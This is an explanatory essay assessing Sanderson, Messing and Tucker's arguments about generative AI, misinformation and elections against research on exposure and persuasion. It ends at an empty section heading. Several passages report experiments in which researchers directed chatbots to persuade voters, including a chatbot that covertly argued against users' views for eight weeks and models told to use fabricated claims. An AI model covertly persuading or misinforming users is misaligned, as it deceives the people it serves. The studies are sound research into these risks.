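# Sanderson and Tucker on generative AI, misinformation and elections

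## What Sanderson and Tucker argued in 2023 and 2024

Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker study social media and politics at New York University. In January 2024, they and their colleague Solomon Messing published *Misunderstood Mechanics*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It asked whether generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) would damage American elections by filling them with misinformation, as many journalists and officials were asking at the start of that election year. Some people expected a deluge of false content, especially on social media. Others found that fear understandable but largely overblown, because past research suggested that extra misinformation would have little effect. The three wrote that both groups might be right, because many of the fears were overblown but AI might still change the media landscape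 in ways that did real harm.

The first half of that answer has more support than the second, because Sanderson and Tucker could point to about a decade of research on social media, misinformation and elections. In the second half, they described what AI "may" and "could" do, and wrote that some of the main assumptions behind this half needed rigorous testing. An election without visible damage would support the first half without refuting the second. The thesis is therefore hard to refute as a whole, and it makes more sense to judge its parts separately.

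Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the people who spread it. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. Tucker uses the terms more loosely, and in 2023 he did not distinguish between "fake news", misinformation and disinformation. This matters little for the argument about elections, since a false story can mislead a voter whether or not the person who posted it believed it.

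### The authors and their centre

At the time of the essay, Sanderson was executive director of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Tucker, a professor of politics, co-directed it with Jonathan Nagler. He was also one of the academic leaders of the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration with Meta in which outside researchers ran experiments on the company's platforms. Messing was a research associate professor at the centre and had spent much of his career in industry. According to CSMaP's notice of his appointment, he had led a data science group at the Pew Research Center, managed teams at Twitter and led the technical work on a large release of Facebook data for misinformation research.

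So the authors knew the platforms from the inside, and several of the studies they relied on came from their own centre. CSMaP's *Annual Report 2023–2024* lists Google among the centre's funders, along with foundations and the National Science Foundation. The authors declared no financial support from any interested party for the essay. Messing has since also become a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Messing's *Bio*. The centre has added AI to its name. CSMAP's *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics* explains that a growing share of its studies no longer dealt with social media, and that many of the newer ones dealt with generative AI.

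### Tucker's argument from cost

On 14 July 2023, six months before the Brookings essay, Tucker published *AI could create a disinformation nightmare in the 2024 election*, an op-ed in the Washington political newspaper The Hill. The text is milder than the headline. Tucker wrote that there was "good reason to be concerned" but also, towards the end, that there were reasons for optimism.

Tucker argued that misinformation has always been part of politics, but spreading it used to take real resources, such as a printing press centuries ago and later access to newspapers, radio or television. Social media let anyone post something for free that might, at least in theory, go viral and reach millions of people. Viral posts could also earn money, and posts that didn't go viral might still reach many people in the poster's own network. But somebody still had to write the false story or doctor the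 picture. By the middle of 2023, AI could produce high-quality text and images, and Tucker expected video to follow before long. Social media had made misinformation easier to spread and AI had now made it easier to produce, and he thought this combination should concern everyone.

A week earlier, Sanderson, Tucker, Messing and Nagler had sent much the same argument, in places word for word, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for public comments on the risks of AI. Their letter, CSMaP's *White House OSTP Comments on AI* (2023), adds some examples. In 2016 a group of Macedonian teenagers had built a network of fake news sites and social media accounts. That took human labour, and generative AI would make such work far cheaper. The signatories also imagined prominent politicians sharing a fake picture of shredded ballots on Election Day and calling their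 supporters to the polling places. They feared that one such image could quickly lead to violence. Lower costs matter little in this second example, because one picture is enough and the danger comes mostly from who shares it.

The argument from cost has a gap, because posting is free but doesn't guarantee an audience. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier raised this objection three months later in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which cites Tucker's op-ed as an example of worries about the quantity and quality of AI-made misinformation that they call overblown. They replied that misinformation was already cheap to produce, that much of it goes unnoticed, and that the real constraint is the cost of reaching people. Tucker had partly allowed for this by writing "at least in theory", but he didn't estimate how many people see false stories or how many change their minds afterwards.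 His argument establishes that more false content could appear at lower cost, but not how this would affect an election.

Tucker thought AI-generated images might be easier to deal with than text, though he admitted this was counterintuitive. Before a platform removes a false article, ranks it lower or attaches a warning, a person or algorithm has to decide what is true. An image generator can add a watermark or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) to each picture it produces. If the mark is hard to remove, social media sites and search engines can automatically label the picture as AI-generated without anyone having to judge whether it is true. Text can escape this kind of labeling because anyone can copy it from one program and paste it into another. Other AI systems then have to detect AI-written text, which leaves more room for ambiguity and accusations of bias.

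Labels of origin would be of limited help because they tell viewers that a machine made a picture, not whether the picture is misleading. A genuine photograph with a false caption would carry no label, and Simon, Altay and Mercier noted that fact-checkers were struggling more with pictures out of context and crude edits than with deepfakes. The CSMaP letter had also raised the practical obstacle that Meta had released a language model people could run on their own computers without restrictions. Someone who runs an image generator in the same way can presumably turn the labels off.

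Tucker did not expect labels to solve the problem by themselves. He wrote that social media platforms are still how misinformation spreads, whether people or machines produce it, so much would depend on the decisions of a few companies. He wanted them to report those decisions openly, and offered the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, as a model.

### A request for users' data

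Sanderson and Tucker published a proposal, *Beyond Red Teaming* (2023), in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 1 November. Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system do something it should not, so that its developers can fix the fault. President Biden had included it in an executive order on AI that same week. Sanderson and Tucker considered it vital but incomplete, because it can show what a bad actor could get from a chatbot but not who actually uses the chatbot, for what purposes, and with what effects.

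Sanderson and Tucker asked AI companies to make it easy for users to donate their data to research. Participants would consent to share a record of their use and answer survey questions, so that researchers could connect what people do with a chatbot to their background, attitudes and beliefs. Other ways of getting the data looked worse. Researchers could capture conversations with a custom browser plug-in, but such tools are expensive to build, hardly work on phones and carry legal risk. A bill to force platforms to share data had made little progress in Congress, and no generative AI company was then large enough to fall under the European data-sharing rules.

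Sanderson and Tucker conceded the main drawback, which is that people who volunteer their data may be unusual in ways that nobody can measure or correct for. A simpler procedure would reduce that problem but not remove it. They also appealed to the companies' self-interest, arguing that as long as outsiders lack data on ordinary use, much of the public evidence about a chatbot will come from people who are trying to make it fail.

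A social media feed contains posts by other people who never agreed to join a study, whereas a chatbot history holds only one user's questions and the replies, and OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of both. Sanderson and Tucker concluded, a little hastily, that donating chatbot histories to researchers did not raise the same privacy problem. A few months later, in *Beyond Competition* (2024), Sanderson was more careful. He called the privacy risks "more limited" and mentioned reports that people were using chatbots to write performance reviews, which contain information about someone else. The paper also raises the question that matters most for elections, which is whether people turn to chatbots for political information and how that affects them.

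### From cost to audience

In July 2023 Tucker asked what it costs to make and spread a falsehood. The Brookings essay instead examines how much false content voters see, which voters see it, and whether it changes what they believe or how they vote.

Whether a false item changes a vote depends on supply, demand, exposure and persuasive effect. Supply is how much false content people produce and at what cost. Demand is how much people seek out, believe and share such content, and it strongly affects how widely an item spreads. Exposure occurs when a person sees the item, whether or not they believe it. The persuasive effect is the change in belief, attitude or vote that exposure causes.

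An invented example shows why the order matters. If false stories reach 200,000 voters in a state and one in a thousand switches from one candidate to the other, 200 votes change and the margin moves by 400. If AI then produces ten times as many stories, but people spend no more time reading them and the same 200,000 voters see them, with the same effect, the result is still 200 votes. That number doubles if the extra stories reach another 200,000 voters who respond in the same way, or if AI makes the stories twice as convincing to the original readers. A larger supply changes votes only through the later steps, exposure and persuasion. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker acknowledged in a footnote that in an evenly split electorate, something that sways very few voters can still tip a very close race.

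Sanderson and Tucker's argument relies on a distinction between the supply of misinformation and the demand for it, since they accepted that AI would change production but doubted that voters would be much affected. Their essay doesn't use the words supply and demand, and refers instead to the "production and diffusion" (spread from person to person) of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier had made the distinction explicit in October 2023, when they wrote that consumption of misinformation is "mostly limited by demand and not by supply". Simon and Altay later split the fear of an AI flood into separate premises about production, reach and persuasion in *Generative AI and elections*, and identified reach as the main bottleneck.

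The op-ed and the essay treat the 2016 election quite differently. In 2023 Tucker recalled it as the point after which experts began to ask whether democracy could survive the internet. In 2024 he and his co-authors used the same period to warn against alarm, arguing that society had probably overestimated the impact of online misinformation then and could make the same mistake with AI. Tucker had already argued in an October 2020 article, included in his *Commentary* list, that Russian troll accounts had probably made little difference in 2016 because they supplied a tiny fraction of campaign content to a highly polarised electorate.

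Sanderson and Tucker kept much of their 2023 position in the 2024 essay. They still list cheaper production as one way AI could do harm, and they repeat a concern from the White House letter that people will find it easier to dismiss real content as fake. Both pieces use the example of Elon Musk, who claimed during a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving technology that some of his past statements could be deepfakes. The essay presents this as a case of the "liar's dividend", the advantage someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. The two pieces are compatible, since production costs can collapse while votes barely change. But the essay no longer moves directly from lower costs to general alarm, because it treats the harm as depending on how audiences respond.

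### How the 2024 essay is built

Sanderson, Messing and Tucker began with three reasons for caution. False news makes up a small part of what the average American reads and watches, a small minority of users sees and shares most of it, and most voters in a polarised country have made up their minds long before election day. None of these reasons depends on how much false content anyone produces.

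They then set out three ways AI could break with that record. First, it could make misinformation more pervasive and more persuasive. Second, combined with TikTok, which recommends videos from outside a user's social graph (the network of accounts they follow and that follow them), it could bring false content to people who are easier to persuade. Third, worry about AI could erode trust and enlarge the liar's dividend. This last danger does not depend on the chain from supply to vote, since a politician can call a real recording fake even if no false item exists.

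The essay closes with three proposals for lawmakers and federal agencies: support research on the social and behavioural effects of generative AI, invest in tested ways to help the public resist misinformation, and pass a law requiring social media platforms to share data with independent researchers. Two months earlier, Sanderson and Tucker had asked AI companies only for voluntary help. In the Brookings essay, they and Messing described access to data from both AI companies and platforms as critical, but the bill they named, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would apply only to platforms.

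## How much false content reaches voters and whether it changes minds

Sanderson, Messing and Tucker drew their three reasons for caution mostly from studies of the 2016 and 2020 elections, before generative AI was in wide use. These studies provide a baseline for how much false content reached Americans, and how it affected their opinions, when people still had to make most of it by hand.

### A small part of the media diet

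According to the Brookings essay, the average American spends about 7.5 hours a day on media, and about 14% of that on news. The figures come from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), which combined large commercial panels tracking television, computer and phone use from January 2016 to December 2018. The average adult spent 54 minutes a day on television news and just under 10 on online news. Fake news took up 0.15% of all media time, or about 40 seconds a day. The researchers used broad definitions, counting morning shows and late-night comedy as news, and hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart as fake news along with outright hoaxes. Stricter definitions made little difference.

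According to the essay, less than 7% of what Facebook users saw was news. This matches a finding by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They used data on all active adult American users in the summer of 2020 and found that news made up 6.7% of the median user's feed. Sanderson and his co-authors also cite a 2021 study from their own centre, in which 89% of the news links people viewed on Facebook led to credible sources.

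The other 11% is a fairly large share of the news but a small share of the feed, which contains little news. Multiplying 11% by the news share of the feed gives about 0.7% of everything on the screen. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured different things, but a more direct measurement is close to it. In an experiment that Nyhan and colleagues ran that autumn, users with an unaltered feed saw about 267 items on a typical day, about two of them from sources that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation.

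All these figures are based on classifying content by its source. Allen and colleagues counted time on any of 98 listed websites as fake news and time on an ordinary newspaper's site as real news, whatever the article contained. They acknowledged that this method misses misleading stories from generally reliable outlets. They also suspected that ordinary news, or avoiding news altogether, contributed more to the public's false beliefs than fake news did.

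Jennifer Allen, the study's lead author, has argued that misleading but accurate stories reach far more people than fabrications. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a county found 40 ballots cast in the names of dead people, but doesn't mention that the county counted two million votes. Fact-checkers would find nothing false in the story, yet some readers would conclude that the election was stolen. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had about 46 times the total impact of everything they did flag, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Rizoiu says no one has quantified this gap for any other subject, so the ratio for elections could be quite different.

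Sanderson, Messing and Tucker had good evidence that fabricated news was rare, but the count left out most misleading content. This omission weakens the essay's first reason for caution.

The baseline is also getting old. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman note that in 2025, for the first time, more American adults reported getting news from social media (54%) than from television. But Facebook's algorithm changes made news less visible on the platform, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

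### How small is the minority?

The essay's claim that a small minority sees most misinformation relies mainly on Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues' *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019). They matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records and followed them from August to early December 2016. 1% of the accounts received 80% of the exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% did almost 80% of the sharing.

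If 1% of users account for 80% of exposures to fake news, how much everyone else sees depends on the total number of exposures. Among 1,000 users with 1,000 exposures, ten people would see 80 fake stories each and the other 990 would see about 0.2 each. With a million exposures, the 990 would see about 200 each. The second case is close to what Grinberg and colleagues found. After they excluded the heaviest accounts, the average timeline contained 204 tweets from fake news sources during the last month of the campaign. Nobody reads a whole timeline, and if people saw one tweet in twenty, the average user saw about ten of these tweets.

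The accounts with the most fake news are a poor guide to what voters read. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of them were probably "cyborgs", accounts that a person controls but software partly runs. Among the other accounts, 16.3% of people on the right got at least 5% of the political links in their feeds from fake news sources, compared with 2.5% of people on the left.

The essay's other figure, that over 90% of respondents shared no fake news on Facebook, comes from *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019). They linked survey answers to the Facebook profiles of 1,191 people and found that 91.5% had shared no articles from fake news sites during the 2016 campaign. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many of these articles as the youngest group. But the researchers couldn't see what appeared in anyone's feed, and about half of the respondents with Facebook accounts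 declined to share their data.

Content can reach many people even when few share it. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which Tucker co-wrote, examines networks of accounts that coordinate their activity and hide who runs them. Meta had identified 49 of these networks, 13 with strategic aims such as political influence and 36 seeking money. Between June 2020 and February 2021, they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of active users, and 3 million on Instagram.

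Most networks reached few people, and three networks accounted for over 70% of the users reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that used fake profiles to pose as ordinary citizens while working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached only 1.3 million people, but resharing by other users brought the total to 13.4 million. Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw this material reshared any of it. A deceptive post can therefore reach millions even when nine people in ten share nothing.

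The 37 million people the networks reached were not necessarily misinformed. The networks deceived people about who was posting, but the posts themselves could be accurate. One group in Kosovo, for example, ran a hijacked comedy page and linked to websites with articles copied from Fox News. Even among study participants who saw any of the networks' content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of only 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

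Appel and colleagues also found that people who saw posts from two of the profit-seeking networks held different beliefs from people who didn't, and were worse at telling true claims from false ones. This association largely disappeared after adjusting for the same people's earlier characteristics. The researchers warned that the result proves neither an effect nor its absence, because unmeasured differences between people could easily distort it.

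Facebook also had a much larger exposed minority than the Twitter figures suggest. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, Tucker and colleagues measured exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The median Facebook user got 1.1% of their content from these sources, as Rizoiu reports, but 23% of users, or 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of all such content. For the most exposed 2.5%, nearly six million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The Twitter and Facebook studies defined exposure differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the essay's account of misinformation reaching very few people fits Twitter in 2016 better than Facebook in 2020.

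### Russia's campaign on Twitter

Sanderson, Messing and Tucker also argued that most voters have already chosen a side. They wrote that 90% of Americans probably knew which party they would vote for in 2024 before they knew the candidate, but this was their own guess and they cited no survey. Their main evidence on persuasion was a study of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts during the 2016 campaign.

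In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis, Tucker and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, asked them afterwards how they voted, and collected posts from the accounts they followed. They estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their timelines. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and people who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the month before the election, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

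Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or a small effect in either direction, but fit poorly with a swing of several points.

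The authors compared this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even at the top of the interval, with 0.78% of Wisconsin's Twitter users switching from Clinton to Trump, the state's margin would have moved by about 0.3 points. This assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, and it counts each switch twice because a switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

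The study's limits matter more than this arithmetic. Nobody assigned people at random to see Russian posts, so the relationship may not be causal in either direction. The researchers knew which posts were in a timeline but not which ones people read. They also left out images and video, other platforms, and the hacking of political opponents. They suggested that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

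### The 2020 feed experiments

Randomised experiments can separate cause from effect, and Tucker co-led a series of them with Meta during the 2020 election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on what they published. In one experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced how often 23,377 consenting Facebook users saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Over three months, the share of such posts in their feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but their answers on eight measures of political attitudes hardly changed.

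The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on these measures, but they could have missed smaller ones. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would be three points.

This experiment is a weak test of the effects of misinformation in particular, because it reduced posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation only from 0.76% to 0.55% of the feed, or by less than one post a day. It also removed content, whereas the worry about AI is that it will add more. Nyhan and colleagues pointed out that removing congenial posts might calm people less than adding them would inflame them.

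The other experiments included showing posts in reverse chronological order, removing reshared posts and paying people to leave the platforms for a while. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* covers several of them. Researchers also removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on political knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

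The chronological-feed experiment has drawn the most serious criticism. Andrew Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the feed under Facebook's normal algorithm than in chronological order. But during the experiment Meta introduced 63 emergency measures against false claims about the election, which changed the "normal" feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used separate data from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% around that time. They concluded that a good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have come from the temporary measures.

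Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in the original paper that their results might have differed under another ranking system. That partly answers the criticism, but they hadn't told readers about the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues' analysis is also uncertain, because the public doesn't know when most of the measures started or what each one did. Their criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation. It has less effect on the finding that people's attitudes stayed the same, though that finding applies to a feed that Meta had partly cleaned up.

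The most direct test came out in July 2026. For about three months around the 2020 election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from some users' feeds, which cut those users' exposure to such content by about 70%. They found no measurable effects on numerous outcomes, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, and trust in the media, even among people who had seen a lot of this content before. This is much better evidence for Sanderson and Tucker's position than anything they could cite in their Brookings essay in January 2024.

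Rizoiu called it good science but had several objections to the conclusions people might draw from it. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so everything they missed stayed in the feed. The emergency measures had already reduced misinformation for everyone, including the control group. The change was also small, about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Twelve of the paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and an independent evaluator of the wider project had described its arrangement with the company as "independence by permission". Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, and the researchers accept that exposure to falsehoods could now increase considerably.

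Three months is also short compared with the years over which people form political opinions. Observational research can cover more ordinary use, and *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* found no substantial link between social media use and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. But all these studies compare individuals. If ranking algorithms reward divisive posts, politicians and publishers may produce more of them for everyone, and an experiment that changes a few thousand feeds won't detect this change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the chronological-feed experiment.

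### When a tiny effect is enough

The essay's footnote on close elections is in tension with its reliance on null results. In a hypothetical state with 5 million voters, suppose 10% (500,000) are open to persuasion. If a false story reaches 5% of them (25,000) and 2% of those it reaches switch sides, 500 people change their vote. If they all switch in the same direction, the margin changes by 1,000 votes.

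A shift of 1,000 votes is 0.02% of the total and would change almost no statewide result, though it would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes. But false stories usually circulate on both sides, so some of the switched votes would cancel out. If 300 of the 500 people switched one way and 200 the other, the margin would move by 200 votes.

None of the experiments could have detected an effect this small. Nyhan and colleagues planned for a sample of 24,480 people, large enough to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice. In the invented state, 500 switches among 5 million voters is a change of 0.01 points, 160 times smaller. The necessary sample grows with the square of that ratio, so an equally reliable test would need over 600 million participants, more people than live in the United States. The null results are good evidence against large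 swings, but they don't rule out that misinformation sometimes decides a close race. It is also hard to show that a false story caused a narrow defeat, since a late advertisement or bad weather could also account for a thousand votes.

The 5% is probably the least certain number in the calculation. In 2016, Russian posts went disproportionately to committed Republicans, who needed little persuasion, so a similar campaign might reach fewer undecided voters than in the example.

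## The risks they still treated as real

Sanderson, Messing and Tucker thought the pattern of 2016 and 2020 might not hold once AI could produce false content cheaply and platforms showed people more posts from strangers.

### The lottery argument

Most false stories reach only a handful of people, but a few break through and spread across the media. The Brookings essay compares this to a lottery. Each additional false story, image or video is another ticket, and someone who buys enough tickets will eventually win.

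If each item independently has a probability p of breaking through, the chance that all n items fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one breaks through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 10% for a thousand items and about 63% for ten thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, because the essay gives no estimate of p.

The argument works only if p stays roughly the same as n grows. If the number of items grows tenfold while people's total attention stays fixed, each item might have a tenth of its earlier chance. Ten thousand items, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would together have the same 10% chance of producing a hit as before. If the tenfold increase only halves p, the chance of a hit rises to about 39%.

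The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If one operator posts thousands of versions of a story from one network of accounts, a platform that finds the network can remove them all at once, and people who ignored the first version will probably ignore the others. But the operator can also see which versions attract attention and make more like them, which would raise p. An item's reach also depends heavily on who passes it on. In 2020, resharing by other users gave Rally Forge's posts about ten times the reach of the firm's own accounts, and cheaper production does not directly increase resharing.

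The arithmetic is correct, but we can't use it to estimate how much AI raises the risk until someone measures how p changes as supply grows. Sanderson and his co-authors knew this and named pervasiveness and persuasiveness as the assumptions that needed testing.

### How persuasive AI can be

Sanderson and Tucker worried that generative AI would make false content more persuasive by making it better tailored and harder to spot. Foreign campaigns had been full of grammatical errors, and convincing fake photos and videos had been hard to make in large numbers. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature, tested the slightly different case of a chatbot that argues about politics with one person at a time.

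Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults for their Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which used 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

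Some participants only read a 200-word AI-written message, which is closer to the false posts and articles that Sanderson and Tucker had in mind. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points. Giving the models information about the person added less than half a point, so tailoring mattered much less than Sanderson and Tucker feared.

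Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' factual claims as accurate, but most of the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to argue with facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. Another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade better than true ones.

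In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's support for candidates, rather than their opinions on issues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

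The effects were larger outside the United States. A chatbot promoting the candidate a person liked less moved opinions by roughly 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the American experiment, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, which fits the essay's claim that polarised voters are hard to move. Accounts differ on which Americans moved most: Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, but Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris.

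Newer models have been more persuasive still. In early 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Less than a year later, three members of the same team found chatbots more persuasive than such advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Chatbot conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

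Some of this improvement may come from writing more. The typical chatbot in the later study wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as before. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached.

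It is less clear that facts are what persuade people. In the 2025 British experiments, instructions to use facts made chatbots more persuasive, but Chen and colleagues used the same instructions and found no overall gain. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so.

A campaign can also affect an election without changing anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported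 the cause.

This exposes a weakness in the essay's third reason for caution. If 90% of Americans already know which party they will vote for, they may be hard to convert, but someone could still persuade them to turn out or stay at home. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a chatbot could get people to a polling station.

### Getting voters into the conversation

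Nearly all these participants were paid to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. A campaign has to find people willing to do this for little or no pay.

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues ran a Facebook and Instagram advertisement that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in the team's survey experiment, the campaign would gain about four votes for every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement.

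The team nevertheless estimated that chatbots could be cheaper than ordinary campaigning, at $48 to $74 per vote compared with $100. This comparison heavily favours the chatbot. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in a survey, but that a video advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut advertising's cost per vote to about $7.

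A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade its existing users without having to recruit anyone. To test this possibility, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

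Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers chose a subject they expected to come up often, and added news stories and suggested topics when it didn't. Even so, 40% of the users the chatbot was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject.

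The rarity of these arguments explains only part of the gap. Among users who did receive one, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the British experiments, it would still be about four times as large as that of hidden persuasion. A less cautious company could also persuade more aggressively, or train its model to persuade, not just change its instructions. But the experiment is good evidence that results from paid conversations don't carry over to ordinary use,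 and it supports Sanderson and Tucker's view that reaching people is a large part of the problem.

### Videos from strangers

Facebook, Instagram and Twitter developed around users' social connections. People tend to follow others who resemble them, so a false story that reaches them usually confirms what they already think. TikTok's "For You" page recommends videos from strangers, so the Brookings essay suggested that AI-made political videos could reach new people there.

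This could matter even if the total number of views stayed the same. Suppose 100,000 people see a false video through their friends, and 5% of them, or 5,000, are undecided. If a recommendation system shows the same video to 100,000 strangers, of whom 20% are undecided, it reaches 20,000 undecided viewers. The Nature experiment gives this idea some support, since American participants' views hardly changed when a chatbot promoted the candidate they already preferred.

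Sanderson, Messing and Tucker added that TikTok's users are younger than Twitter's and may be less interested in politics. Although older people share more misinformation, the researchers cited studies suggesting that younger people are more likely to believe it. They asked whether TikTok's recommendations and young audience could together make misinformation more effective.

The answer might be no. A system that learns what people like to watch will presumably show fewer political videos to people who skip them, and those people are often the undecided voters. Young people who do see and believe a false video may not vote.

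The chatbot experiments used text, and the 2020 Meta experiments changed Facebook and Instagram feeds before AI-made video was common, so neither can settle whether AI-made political video on TikTok changes users' opinions. A proper test would have to measure how much of this video TikTok recommends, which users see it, and whether their opinions change compared with similar users who don't see it.

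The question also applies to TikTok's older rivals, which, according to the essay, had begun to copy it by showing people more posts from outside their networks. A small minority of users saw most of the fake news on Twitter in 2016, partly because of whom they followed. That finding becomes a less reliable guide to today's audiences as platforms choose more of the posts people see.

### Worry as a harm in itself

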